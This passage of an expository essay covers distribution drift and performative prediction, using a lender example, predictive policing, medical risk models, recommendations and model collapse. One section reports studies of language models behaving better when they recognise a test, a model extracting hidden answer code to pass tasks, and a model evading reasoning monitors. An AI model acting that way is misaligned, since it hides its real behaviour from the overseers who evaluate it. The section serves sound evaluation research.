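The error is smallest when w^(3/2) = 5,000, which gives a window of about 290 loans and an error of about 0.044. With 100 loans the error is 0.055, and with 1,000 it is 0.066. With all 10,000 it is 0.505, and nearly all of that error comes from old loans that no longer represent the market. If the rate moved a tenth as fast, the best window would be about 1,360 loans, and the error would fall only to about 0.020.

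A sudden jump breaks the assumption that drift is limited. If the default rate jumps by ten percentage points, an estimate from the last 290 loans will still be off by about five points after 145 more loans have closed. Late outcomes are a bigger problem, because at 500 loans a month, a two-year wait covers 12,000 loans, over which a drift of 0.0001 per loan could add up to 1.2. A default rate cannot move by more than 1, so this limit on drift does not narrow the range of possible default rates for people applying today.

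If the lender retrains only after an alarm, it doesn't have to fix a window beforehand, but it has few new cases to learn from. The neural network's alarm typically went off after 55 red wines, and an average over that many would have a standard error of up to 0.067. Both policies also need a figure from outside the data, either the speed of future drift or the size of change worth catching, just as the lender needed Δ.

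Defenders of the optimality view can avoid this choice by having the lender run models trained on the last 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 loans side by side and weight their forecasts by past success. With four methods and 1,000 rounds, Schurz's bound keeps the weighted average's success rate within about 0.066 of the best window's, whether the market drifts, jumps or stays still. The lender still has to see outcomes promptly. Vovk's bettor for the digits uses a similar technique, shifting its capital towards whichever way of betting has lately done best.

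### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers of language models rely on tests before release, much as the lender relies on its held-out borrowers. A borrower's file is the same whether or not it is in the test set, but a language model may behave differently if something in the prompt indicates that the task is a test. If it does, test cases and real cases are not exchangeable, even if the tasks are otherwise alike.

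Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised this. Newer evidence concerns whether recognition changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat. With one extra line at the start of the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

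The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from one line in one environment. But they can be used to illustrate how much tests could understate cheating in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of the cases it classifies as tests and 34% of the others, and that it classifies 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones as tests. It will cheat in about 12% of test cases and 31% of real ones. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 12% estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap between the two rates.

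Companies' own assessments suggest that models often recognize tests. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2, and investigators examined Mythos's internal workings during simulated audits. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which cites these figures, objects that Anthropic does not report in which direction the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results, because a model that behaves better when it spots a test will look safer than it is, while one that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario might look less safe than it is.

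OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which counted only awareness that affected a choice. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarising OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), says that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz thinks that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests become more misleading as models get better at spotting them. This may be right, but the scores alone cannot confirm it, since they would look the same if behaviour in real use had not changed.

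Test scores can also fail to carry over to deployment because a model exploits the test. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Succeeding this way doesn't show how well the model would do on work that has no hidden answer.

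Recognition does no harm if behaviour stays the same, just as P and Q can be far apart while a model's risk barely changes. The same post calls this evaluation invariance. Like the assumptions about borrowers, it is an invariance assumption, but developers can test it by experiment. Adding or removing cues at random and comparing the results gives stronger evidence than an association in old records. But each experiment covers only the cues someone thought to vary, and the jump between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that a result for one model may not hold for the next.

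Another approach is to make the test cases as much like real ones as possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had drawn these tasks at random, the result would extend to its other internal tasks of that period, by the clerk's argument about unread loan files, provided that Astra acted in the simulation as it does in real use. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

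A developer could also let a bettor watch the model in real use and raise an alarm if misbehaviour became more common than in the tests. The bettor would need a score for each case, which could come from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI cautions that reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in that text, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors. If the model misbehaved more often but the monitor missed the extra cases, the scores would not change and the bettor would raise no alarm.

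## How a deployed model changes the data it predicts

A monitor can show the lender that its borrowers are changing, but not whether the lender is causing the change. Suppose the lender's model predicts more defaults than before, so the lender raises its interest rates. The higher payments cause some borrowers to default who would otherwise have repaid. This is feedback shift, because the lender's use of the model changed the data. Outside drift, such as that caused by a recession, would have happened even if the lender had never used the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the two "performative" and "intrinsic" drift, and notes that both can occur at once.

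With feedback, relying on the assumption that new data will resemble old data can make it false. The lender sets its prices on the assumption that next year's borrowers will default as often as past ones did, and those prices change how often borrowers default. The forecast might have been right if the lender had not used it. Outside drift can also make the assumption false, but relying on the assumption does not affect whether that happens, just as Hume's expectation that bread would nourish him did not affect whether it did.

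### From public forecasts to a distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome after publishing the forecast ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, some forecast satisfies R(ŷ) = ŷ, because the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal, ends on or below it, and so must meet it somewhere.

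Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, in a framework called performative prediction. It replaces the single distribution of standard theory with a distribution map, D(θ), the function from a deployed model θ to the data distribution that its deployment produces. The map can cover changes in features as well as outcomes, as when applicants pay off a credit card to look safer. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it produces:

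PR(θ) = expected loss of θ under D(θ).

In this definition, the model both makes the predictions and influences the data. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The lender can fit a new model to its latest data and see whether it does better than the deployed one. To check optimality, the lender would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since a stable model fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, even if another model would have a lower loss once deployed.

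### A forecast that raises the default rate

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the lender's model is a single number θ, the predicted share of borrowers who will default. Everyone pays the same interest rate, which the lender raises when θ is higher. The true default rate is then

0.1 + 0.5θ.

If the lender predicts no defaults, it charges its lowest price and 10% of borrowers default. Each percentage point it adds to the predicted default rate raises the actual rate by half a point.

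The lender's old records show a 10% default rate, so it starts by predicting 0.10. Its new prices raise the rate to 15%. It retrains and predicts 0.15, which raises the rate to 17.5%. The next prediction is 0.175, and the rate becomes 18.75%. The predictions approach 0.20, which is stable because predicting 0.20 produces a default rate of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

Now score each prediction by its squared loss, (outcome − θ)², where a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable prediction, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. In general,

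PR(θ) = (0.1 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.9 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.1 + 0.3θ.

Since θ cannot be negative, the performative risk is lowest at θ = 0, where it is 0.10. The model then predicts that nobody will default, but 10% of borrowers do, so the optimal prediction is inaccurate, unlike the stable one.

The inaccurate prediction has the lower loss because individual outcomes are easier to predict when few people default. Even an accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.16 when 20% of borrowers default, but only 0.09 when 10% do. Predicting zero in the second case raises the loss only to 0.10.

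Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning fits the present data better, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. If the lender lowers its prediction from 0.20 to zero, its loss on the present data rises from 0.16 to 0.20, but the resulting shift in the data then lowers the loss to 0.10. The lender's records show only the increase, so the change looks like a mistake.

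Steering helps the borrowers here, but with stronger feedback it could hurt them. If the default rate were 0.1 + 0.9θ, the performative risk would be 0.1 + 0.7θ − 0.8θ², which is 0.10 at θ = 0 and falls to its minimum of zero at θ = 1. The optimal model would therefore predict that everyone will default, and the lender would charge so much that everyone did. That model is also stable, and retraining from 0.10 would slowly approach it, through 0.19 and 0.271. Stability and optimality depend only on prediction loss, so a model can have both properties and still ruin the lender and its customers.

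### When retraining settles

In the original example, each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence that depends on three quantities.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. For two default rates it is just the difference between them, so the lender's ε is 0.5.
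- The strong convexity of the loss, μ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. For squared loss it is 2.
- The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how much its slope with respect to θ can change when a data point moves by one unit. The slope of the squared loss is 2(θ − outcome), so β is also 2.

If ε is less than μ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/μ. For the lender, εβ/μ is 0.5 × 2/2, or 0.5.

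If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the expected loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. Since the slope rises at a rate of at least μ as the model moves, the models that best fit the two datasets are at most βεd/μ apart. If εβ/μ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings the models closer together by at least that factor, and repeated retraining converges.

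Weak feedback also keeps the stable model near the optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give 2Lε/μ as an upper bound on the distance between the two models, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the lender's case, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.20.

### When it does not

If the feedback is too strong, retraining can move away from a stable model. Suppose a high predicted default rate θ leads the lender to offer payment holidays, which prevent so many defaults that the true rate is 0.44 − 1.2θ, or zero if that is negative. A prediction of 0.20 is stable. But if the lender starts at 0.21, retraining gives 0.188, then 0.214, then 0.183, and each swing is 20% larger than the last. Eventually the predictions alternate between zero and 0.44, because 44% of borrowers default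 when the lender predicts no defaults and offers no help, and a prediction of 44% then leads it to offer enough help to prevent every default.

Strong feedback in the other direction makes predictions rise with each retraining. If the default rate is 0.1 + 1.2θ, capped at 1, retraining from 0.10 gives 0.22, 0.364 and 0.537, and the rate soon reaches 100%. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. If the lender adds δθ² to its loss, each new prediction is the observed default rate divided by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges when the feedback coefficient, here 1.2, is smaller than 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 0.33.

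But the true default rate is then 50%, so the penalty stabilizes the model by making its predictions wrong. Hardt acknowledges that only the ranking of alternatives survives, not the absolute numbers. A ranking might help the lender choose between applicants, but the lender needs the absolute numbers to set prices. Even the ranking can be wrong if some applicants respond to predictions more strongly than others.

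Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose the lender offers a fixed package of payment holidays whenever it predicts a default rate of at least 15%, and that the true rate is 10% with the package and 20% without it. Any prediction of at least 15% leads to a rate of 10%, and any lower prediction leads to a rate of 20%, so no prediction can come true. Simon's argument does not apply because the default rate drops abruptly when the prediction reaches 15%.

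Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, argue that such jumps occur whenever people act on a threshold, as doctors do when they treat everyone above a certain risk. They call the usual restrictions on feedback "patently false in practice". This goes a little too far, because a threshold for individuals need not make the whole population jump. If applicants' scores are well spread out, a small change to the model takes only a few of them across the line. But strong feedback is a problem even without jumps. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a stable model can then be computationally intractable, although one exists. (They avoid the difficulty by letting the lender choose at random among several models, which can always achieve a weaker kind of stability.)

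### Feedback and outside drift together

So far, the lender's prices have been the only cause of change. In practice a recession may arrive while the lender is still adjusting to the effects of its own model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two causes in a mixture. Writing O_t for a distribution that the lender does not affect, and α_t for its share of the data in round t, the data come from

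D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t O_t.

When α_t is 0, all change comes from feedback, and when it is 1, all change comes from outside.

Suppose a fifth of the lender's borrowers have old fixed-price contracts, so the lender's predictions do not affect their default rate, q. The other four fifths default at the rate 0.1 + 0.5θ. The overall default rate is 0.8(0.1 + 0.5θ) + 0.2q. If q is 10%, this equals 0.10 + 0.4θ, and the stable prediction is about 0.167.

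Lee and Zrnic prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/μ. For this lender the factor is 0.4, compared with 0.5 when every borrower responds to its prices. A larger share of unaffected borrowers makes retraining converge faster and under stronger feedback. With α = 0.2, retraining converges for any ε below 1.25, compared with a limit of 1 when every borrower responds.

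The stable model now changes with q, and feedback amplifies this outside drift. If q rises from 10% to 40%, the direct effect adds six percentage points to the overall default rate. But the stable prediction rises by ten points, from 0.167 to 0.267, because the lender responds to the extra defaults by raising prices, which causes more defaults.

To measure how well retraining keeps up, Lee and Zrnic define a form of regret that adds up, over all rounds, the deployed model's performative risk minus that of the current stable model. If γ is the largest contraction factor and is below 1, then

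regret ≤ L/(1 − γ) × (starting distance + path length).

L is now the fastest rate at which performative risk can change with θ. The starting distance is the gap between the lender's first model and the first stable one, and the path length is the total distance the stable model moves.

For this lender, L is 0.6 and γ is 0.4, so the multiplier is 1. If the lender starts at the stable prediction and q jumps from 10% to 40% once in ten annual rounds, its total regret is at most 0.10, or 0.01 a year. If q instead alternates between 10% and 40% every year, the stable prediction moves nine times and the limit on total regret is 0.90, or 0.09 a year. The yearly figure is more than half the average loss of the stable models, so the guarantee is weak. Like retraining on a window of recent loans, this method depends on the outside world changing slowly.

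Low regret in this sense also doesn't imply low loss, because regret is measured against stable models, which may perform poorly. In the example, a lender whose predictions lag behind a rising stable prediction has a lower loss than the stable model, because lower predictions keep prices and defaults down.

Lee and Zrnic ran simulations, based on credit records of 30,000 people, in which some applicants altered their features to improve their scores. When the outside component changed at random every round, regret was lower the faster its share shrank. When it stayed fixed, regret was lower if its share remained large. These results fit the theory, but the simulated applicants followed a formula that Lee and Zrnic chose, so the results are not evidence about how real applicants respond.

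### Uniformity at the level of the map

Performative prediction drops the assumption that the data come from a fixed distribution, but it assumes a fixed map from models to distributions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this map stateless, meaning that a given model produces the same distribution whenever anyone deploys it. This assumption again relies on the uniformity principle, applied to how borrowers respond to a model rather than to how often they default.

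Hume's argument also applies here, since borrowers who tolerated a price rise last year could default in large numbers after the same rise next year.

More elaborate versions of the theory also assume a fixed rule. Lee and Zrnic let the outside component change in any way, but keep the map inside their mixture fixed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which people adapt gradually, so the data depend on the previous round as well as on the model. These versions replace the map with a fixed transition rule. A theorist could let that rule change too, but would then need an assumption about how it changes.

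The new assumption may still be easier to defend than the old one. If the lender's prices have varied, a constant default rate is hard to believe, but a constant response to prices may be plausible, and the lender can investigate it. Hardt shows that this takes little data if the map is a straight line. If the lender's successive predictions are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.175, it can divide the second change by the first (0.025/0.05) to get the feedback coefficient of 0.5, then calculate the stable prediction of 0.20 without retraining again.

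Outside drift makes this calculation give the wrong answer. Suppose a mild recession between the two rounds raises the constant in the formula from 0.10 to 0.12. The third prediction is then 0.195 instead of 0.175, and the ratio of the changes is 0.9. The lender would conclude that the feedback strength is 0.9 and the stable default rate is 60%, when the true figures are 0.5 and 24%. Hardt notes that once the environment varies, successive changes no longer isolate the feedback without further assumptions about how the environment varies.

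Even if the distribution map never changes, the lender has observed it only for the models it has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Researchers usually take ordinary data and add an invented response, as Lee and Zrnic did.

This matters most for optimality. Suppose the lender has never predicted a default rate below 10%. Extending the straight line to θ = 0 gives a default rate of 10% and a loss of 0.10. But, as in Goodman's problem about unobserved emeralds, another map could agree with the line at every prediction the lender has used and differ at untried ones. It could give a default rate of 40% at zero, perhaps because very cheap loans attract people who borrow more than they can repay. The supposedly optimal model would then have a loss of 0.40.

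A limit on sensitivity narrows the possible losses, but not enough for the lender to tell which model is better. The lender knows that a prediction of 0.10 produced a default rate of 15%. If ε is 0.5, the default rate at a prediction of zero must be between 10% and 20%, so the loss there is between 0.10 and 0.20. The stable model's loss, 0.16, falls within that range. The limit must also hold for every pair of models, including untried ones. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating the sensitivity from data as a key step towards valid confidence regions, but the lender can apply an estimate from its past models to a very different one only if it assumes that the map behaves similarly for that model.

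The lender may not see all the data that its deployed models produce. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders that observe repayment only for the applicants they accept. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, but the model can raise its score for one group only by lowering it for another. The lender accepts only the favoured group, a tenth of all applicants, and all of them repay. Retraining on those records makes the model favour that group as strongly as it can, whereas retraining on the full data would make it treat both groups alike. The model doesn't affect borrowers' behaviour in this example, so retraining can go wrong even when the map is constant.

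Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting upper and lower limits on how likely rejected applicants are to repay, then training for the worst case within those limits. If retraining on complete data would converge, this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable model, and narrower limits give a tighter bound. Limits of 0 and 1 are always correct but uninformative. To narrow them, the lender needs outside knowledge or an assumption about how fast repayment rates respond to its models.

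The lender can test the effects of feedback by deploying a different model, whereas it cannot test the effects of outside drift by causing a recession. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that deploys two slightly different models in each round, for instance on two halves of the population, and moves towards the one with the lower loss. The lender could offer a random half of its applicants a lower price and compare defaults two years later. It would then know how borrowers responded to those two prices at that time, but it would still have to assume that later borrowers will respond the same way.

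## Feedback in policing, medicine, recommendation and language models

Police departments that forecast crime have a version of the lender's problem. A patrol may prevent crimes, but it also records crimes that would otherwise have been missed, and the department uses its records to make the next forecast. Hospitals, recommendation services and developers of language models can also train on data that their earlier models affected. Some of the evidence comes from field experiments, but much of it is simulations and theorems about simplified cases.

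### An urn of crime records

Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated patrols in Oakland, using records of drug crime and a forecasting method that police in Los Angeles had tried. The method kept sending patrols to minority and low-income neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues (2018) explained mathematically how such a feedback loop can grow out of control. In their model, a department has one patrol and two neighbourhoods, A and B.

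1. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and blue for B.
2. Each day a dispatcher draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the patrol to that neighbourhood.
3. If the patrol finds a crime there, the dispatcher adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B have the same amount of crime, but 60 of the first 100 records come from A because the police used to patrol it more. The patrol goes to A on 60% of days. It finds crimes equally often in both places, so A also supplies 60% of the new records, and its expected share of all the records stays at 60%. The actual share moves around before settling, usually within about five points of 60%. Collecting more data does not correct the early imbalance, because the imbalance determines where the new data come from.

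Small differences in crime make the split of patrols more lopsided. If the patrol finds a crime on 10% of its days in A and 8% of its days in B, a fair split would give A about 56% of the patrols. But B's records grow only as the 0.8th power of A's. If each starts with 50 records, then by the time A has 5,000, B will typically have about 2,000, and A will be getting more than 70% of the patrols. In the long run A gets nearly all of them.

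Ensign and colleagues proposed that when the patrol finds a crime in A, the dispatcher should add a ball for A only with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and vice versa. With a 60/40 split, the patrol goes to A 60% of the time and the dispatcher keeps 40% of what it finds there, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The calculation for B is 0.4 × 0.6, which is also 0.24. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, they now add records at the same rate, and A's share drifts back to 50%. If the discovery rates are 10% in A and 8% in B, A's share settles at the fair 56%.

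The correction works only if every neighbourhood has some chance of a patrol, which may not be true in real systems. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a jurisdiction where PredPol's software scored squares 500 feet across and sent officers the 24 highest-scoring squares in each district for every shift. If the software never picks a square, reweighting cannot make up for the missing patrols. The urn model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime.

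Residents' reports do not depend on where the patrol went, so they weaken the feedback, but they do not remove it. If residents report crimes in each neighbourhood as often as a daily patrol there would find them, A's share in the 10% and 8% example settles at about 58%, close to the fair split. If they report crimes a tenth as often, it settles at about 76%.

### Simulations with real cities

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's 2019 crime records. It compared PredPol's method, which gives recent crimes more weight, with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. One version of hot spots policing used a month of records and another used a year or more. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting each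 crime in the same neighbourhood, two officers had a 75% chance between them, and only detected or reported crimes entered the next day's records.

The eight settings differed in the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of officers sent to mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods. But with PredPol's method, officers became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. This happened in six settings with the one-month version of hot spots policing and in three with the longer version. By the last day, the longer version was the most accurate in six settings.

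The direction of the bias also depended on the crime records used. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's method increasingly favoured patrols in Black neighbourhoods, as critics had expected, but with records of all crimes it shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings.

These trends may not all be due to feedback. Semsar and colleagues used real crimes, whose locations changed during the year, and they ran no simulation without feedback for comparison. They acknowledge that longer runs would make the effects of feedback and shifting crime even harder to separate. They also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. An earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on Bogotá, suggests that differences in reporting matter. In it, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

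Chapman and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2022, using invented crimes spread at random and simulating patrols with and without feedback. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but only when patrols affected the crime records. They attributed the hot spots to assumptions built into the model. Semsar and colleagues object that removing feedback changed the data but not the model, so the result counts against that explanation. They add that limited resources could have created the hot spots, since only ten areas received patrols.

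### What happened when police used the forecasts

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police took part in a randomised trial. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested. Arrests in the algorithm's target areas were about double those in the analysts' areas, but so much more crime occurred there that arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

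This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts did, but much weaker evidence about feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so crimes recorded on one kind of day went into the records for both. A slow distortion would have affected both kinds of day and not appeared as a difference between them. As Brantingham and colleagues say, the comparison also cannot show whether arrests were already biased.

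The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests. If it had used arrests, the extra arrests in its target areas would have raised its later forecasts there. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism might be justified for a system based on arrests or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

Jabri's study separates these effects better because it compares places with similar predicted risk. In November 2019, a police force in a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used. The software kept calculating the old set of target squares but no longer showed that set to officers. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers had been told to patrol with squares they would have been told to patrol under the old settings.

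Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per thousand target squares, and Jabri found no sign that it moved to neighbouring areas. There was suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. A burglary forecast helps prevent the burglaries it predicts when patrols deter burglars, whereas a forecast based on traffic offences would appear to come true when officers stop more drivers. The software in this jurisdiction did not use traffic offences, so this second kind of feedback did not occur, but arrests still became more unequal between Black and White people.

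The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes another randomised experiment, in Philadelphia. Property crime fell by 31% where marked police cars patrolled the predicted areas, while violent crime did not change. The fall amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas, so it is weak evidence that the patrols deterred crime.

Measuring a complete feedback loop would require records of where officers went. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) could not establish whether officers had spent their free time in the predicted areas, as PredPol recommended. The few departments that answered said either that they could not recall or that no arrests had followed. Many early programmes have since ended or changed, according to the National Academies proceedings, but police software now commonly includes some form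 of crime prediction.

### Prognoses that change treatment

In medicine, a prediction can affect the outcome as well as the record of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, illustrates this with two hospital models. If the first gives a patient a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the second gives a patient a high risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

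*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a model whose predictions are self-fulfilling can harm patients while its accuracy remains good. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 people with a certain cancer. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survived a year, and of the 100 with slow-growing ones, 60 did. A model trained on these records predicts a 40% chance of survival for the first group and 60% for the second. Doctors then stop treating patients whose predicted chance is below 50%, to spare them the burden of treatment. But treatment had been helping those patients, and without it only 20 of the next 100 with fast-growing tumours survive.

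Such models are usually judged by their discrimination, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, with ties counting as half. Once doctors use the model, its discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though 20 more patients in every 200 die. It rises because more of the patients with a poor prognosis now die.

A hospital that also checked calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match observed rates, would notice the problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for people with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, the new one will predict 20%, which is correct as long as nobody treats these patients. In the terms of performative prediction, the new model is stable. Its training data contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the data cannot show that treatment would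 double the survival rate.

Good calibration is a poor test of whether a medical model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed outcomes. If 40% of a group survived before deployment and 40% survive afterwards, the model did not change that group's survival rate. If doctors save more lives by using the model, some of its survival forecasts will be too low.

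These results show what can happen, but not how often it happens in hospitals. A doctor may withhold treatment because it really would be futile, and the outcome would then have been the same without the prediction. The records of untreated patients look the same whether or not treatment would have helped.

### Retraining on a model's own success

The hospital that arranges follow-up care has the opposite problem. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 discharged patients have a 50% chance of returning within a month and the other 800 have a 10% chance. Without follow-up care, 180 patients return. If the model identifies the 200 and follow-up care lowers their chance to 10%, only 100 patients return.

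If the hospital retrains on the new records, everybody appears to have a 10% risk. The features that identified the 200 no longer predict anything, so the new model flags nobody, the follow-up care stops, and returns rise back to 180. The next retraining produces the original model again, and the hospital keeps alternating between the two, like the lender that offered payment holidays.

Recording who received follow-up care would help the hospital predict patients' risk without that care. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest predicting loan default at a given interest rate. But if every high-risk patient received follow-up care, the new records would include no similar patients who went without it. The hospital would have to rely on older records, which assumes that nothing else has changed, or randomly withhold follow-up care from some high-risk patients, which doctors might reasonably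 refuse to do.

Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues take from Kim and Perdomo. The schools want the help to prove these predictions wrong, so when a pupil graduates despite the prediction, the model's error may mean that the programme worked.

People can also change their own behavior in response to a model. Fybish and Susnjak imagine patients who exaggerate their symptoms at discharge because they know a high-risk label brings extra follow-up care. The features then become less predictive, even if that care has no effect.

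### Recommendations

A video service can only learn what people think of the videos it shows them. It also decides how prominently to show each one, so predicting a high viewing time for a video helps to produce that viewing time. Hardt, citing 2024 work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, says that this influence is too large in real settings to treat as a small error.

The urn model suggests how this could reduce variety. Suppose two equally good new songs have been played once each, and a music service plays every new listener one of them, with probabilities proportional to past plays. Each song's eventual share of the plays is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that luck alone gives one of them more than 90% of all plays. If the service instead always plays whichever song is ahead, the song that breaks the tie gets every later play.

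*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* contains a more encouraging theorem. Let the time people spend on a video be α times its quality plus β times the service's prediction. After each round of retraining, the service rescales all its predictions to the same overall size, which keeps their ranking. Hardt measures how far the predictions are from quality as an angle φ, which is 0° when they are proportional to quality and 90° when they are unrelated to it. If β is not negative and the predictions do not start out exactly opposite to quality, then after t rounds

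tan(φ_t/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))^t × tan(φ_0/2).

Suppose a tenth of the effect comes from quality and nine tenths from the service's own ranking, so β/(α + β) is 0.9. If the initial predictions are unrelated to quality, the angle between the predictions and quality is at most about 38° after 10 rounds and 11° after 22. The predictions end up in order of quality because quality shifts them in the same direction every round, while the effect of the starting point fades.

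This differs from the urn, where an early lead never fades, because quality directly affects the data for every video in every round. Hardt assumes that every kind of video stays in the data however the ranking changes. A service that stops showing some videos breaks this assumption and will not discover that they were good. It could show a few videos at random and weight each view in inverse proportion to the chance that the video was shown, much as Ensign and colleagues discounted crimes from heavily patrolled neighbourhoods.

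The theorem also assumes that prominence affects all videos equally. If it doesn't, a worse video can rank higher because people respond more to its position. Without the rescaling, Hardt's formula for unequal effects gives a stable prediction of quality/(1 − β), where quality is measured in minutes of viewing and each video has its own β. A video with a quality of one minute and a β of 0.8 has a stable prediction of five minutes, compared with four minutes for a video with a quality of two minutes and a β of 0.5.

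Users, like videos, can disappear from the data. Fybish and Susnjak describe a sampling loop in which each round of decisions reduces some group's presence in the next training set. Suppose a service's predictions are wrong 10% of the time for four fifths of its users and 30% of the time for the rest, an average of 14%. If half of the second group leaves, the average error falls to about 12%, even though the predictions have not improved for anyone.

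### Language models trained on generated text

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, some of which earlier language models wrote. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of models, each on text from the one before, and found that quality fell with each generation, which they called model collapse. Rare content tends to disappear first. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A simple model that copies the frequencies in its sample would then never produce the word, and no later model in the chain could learn it.

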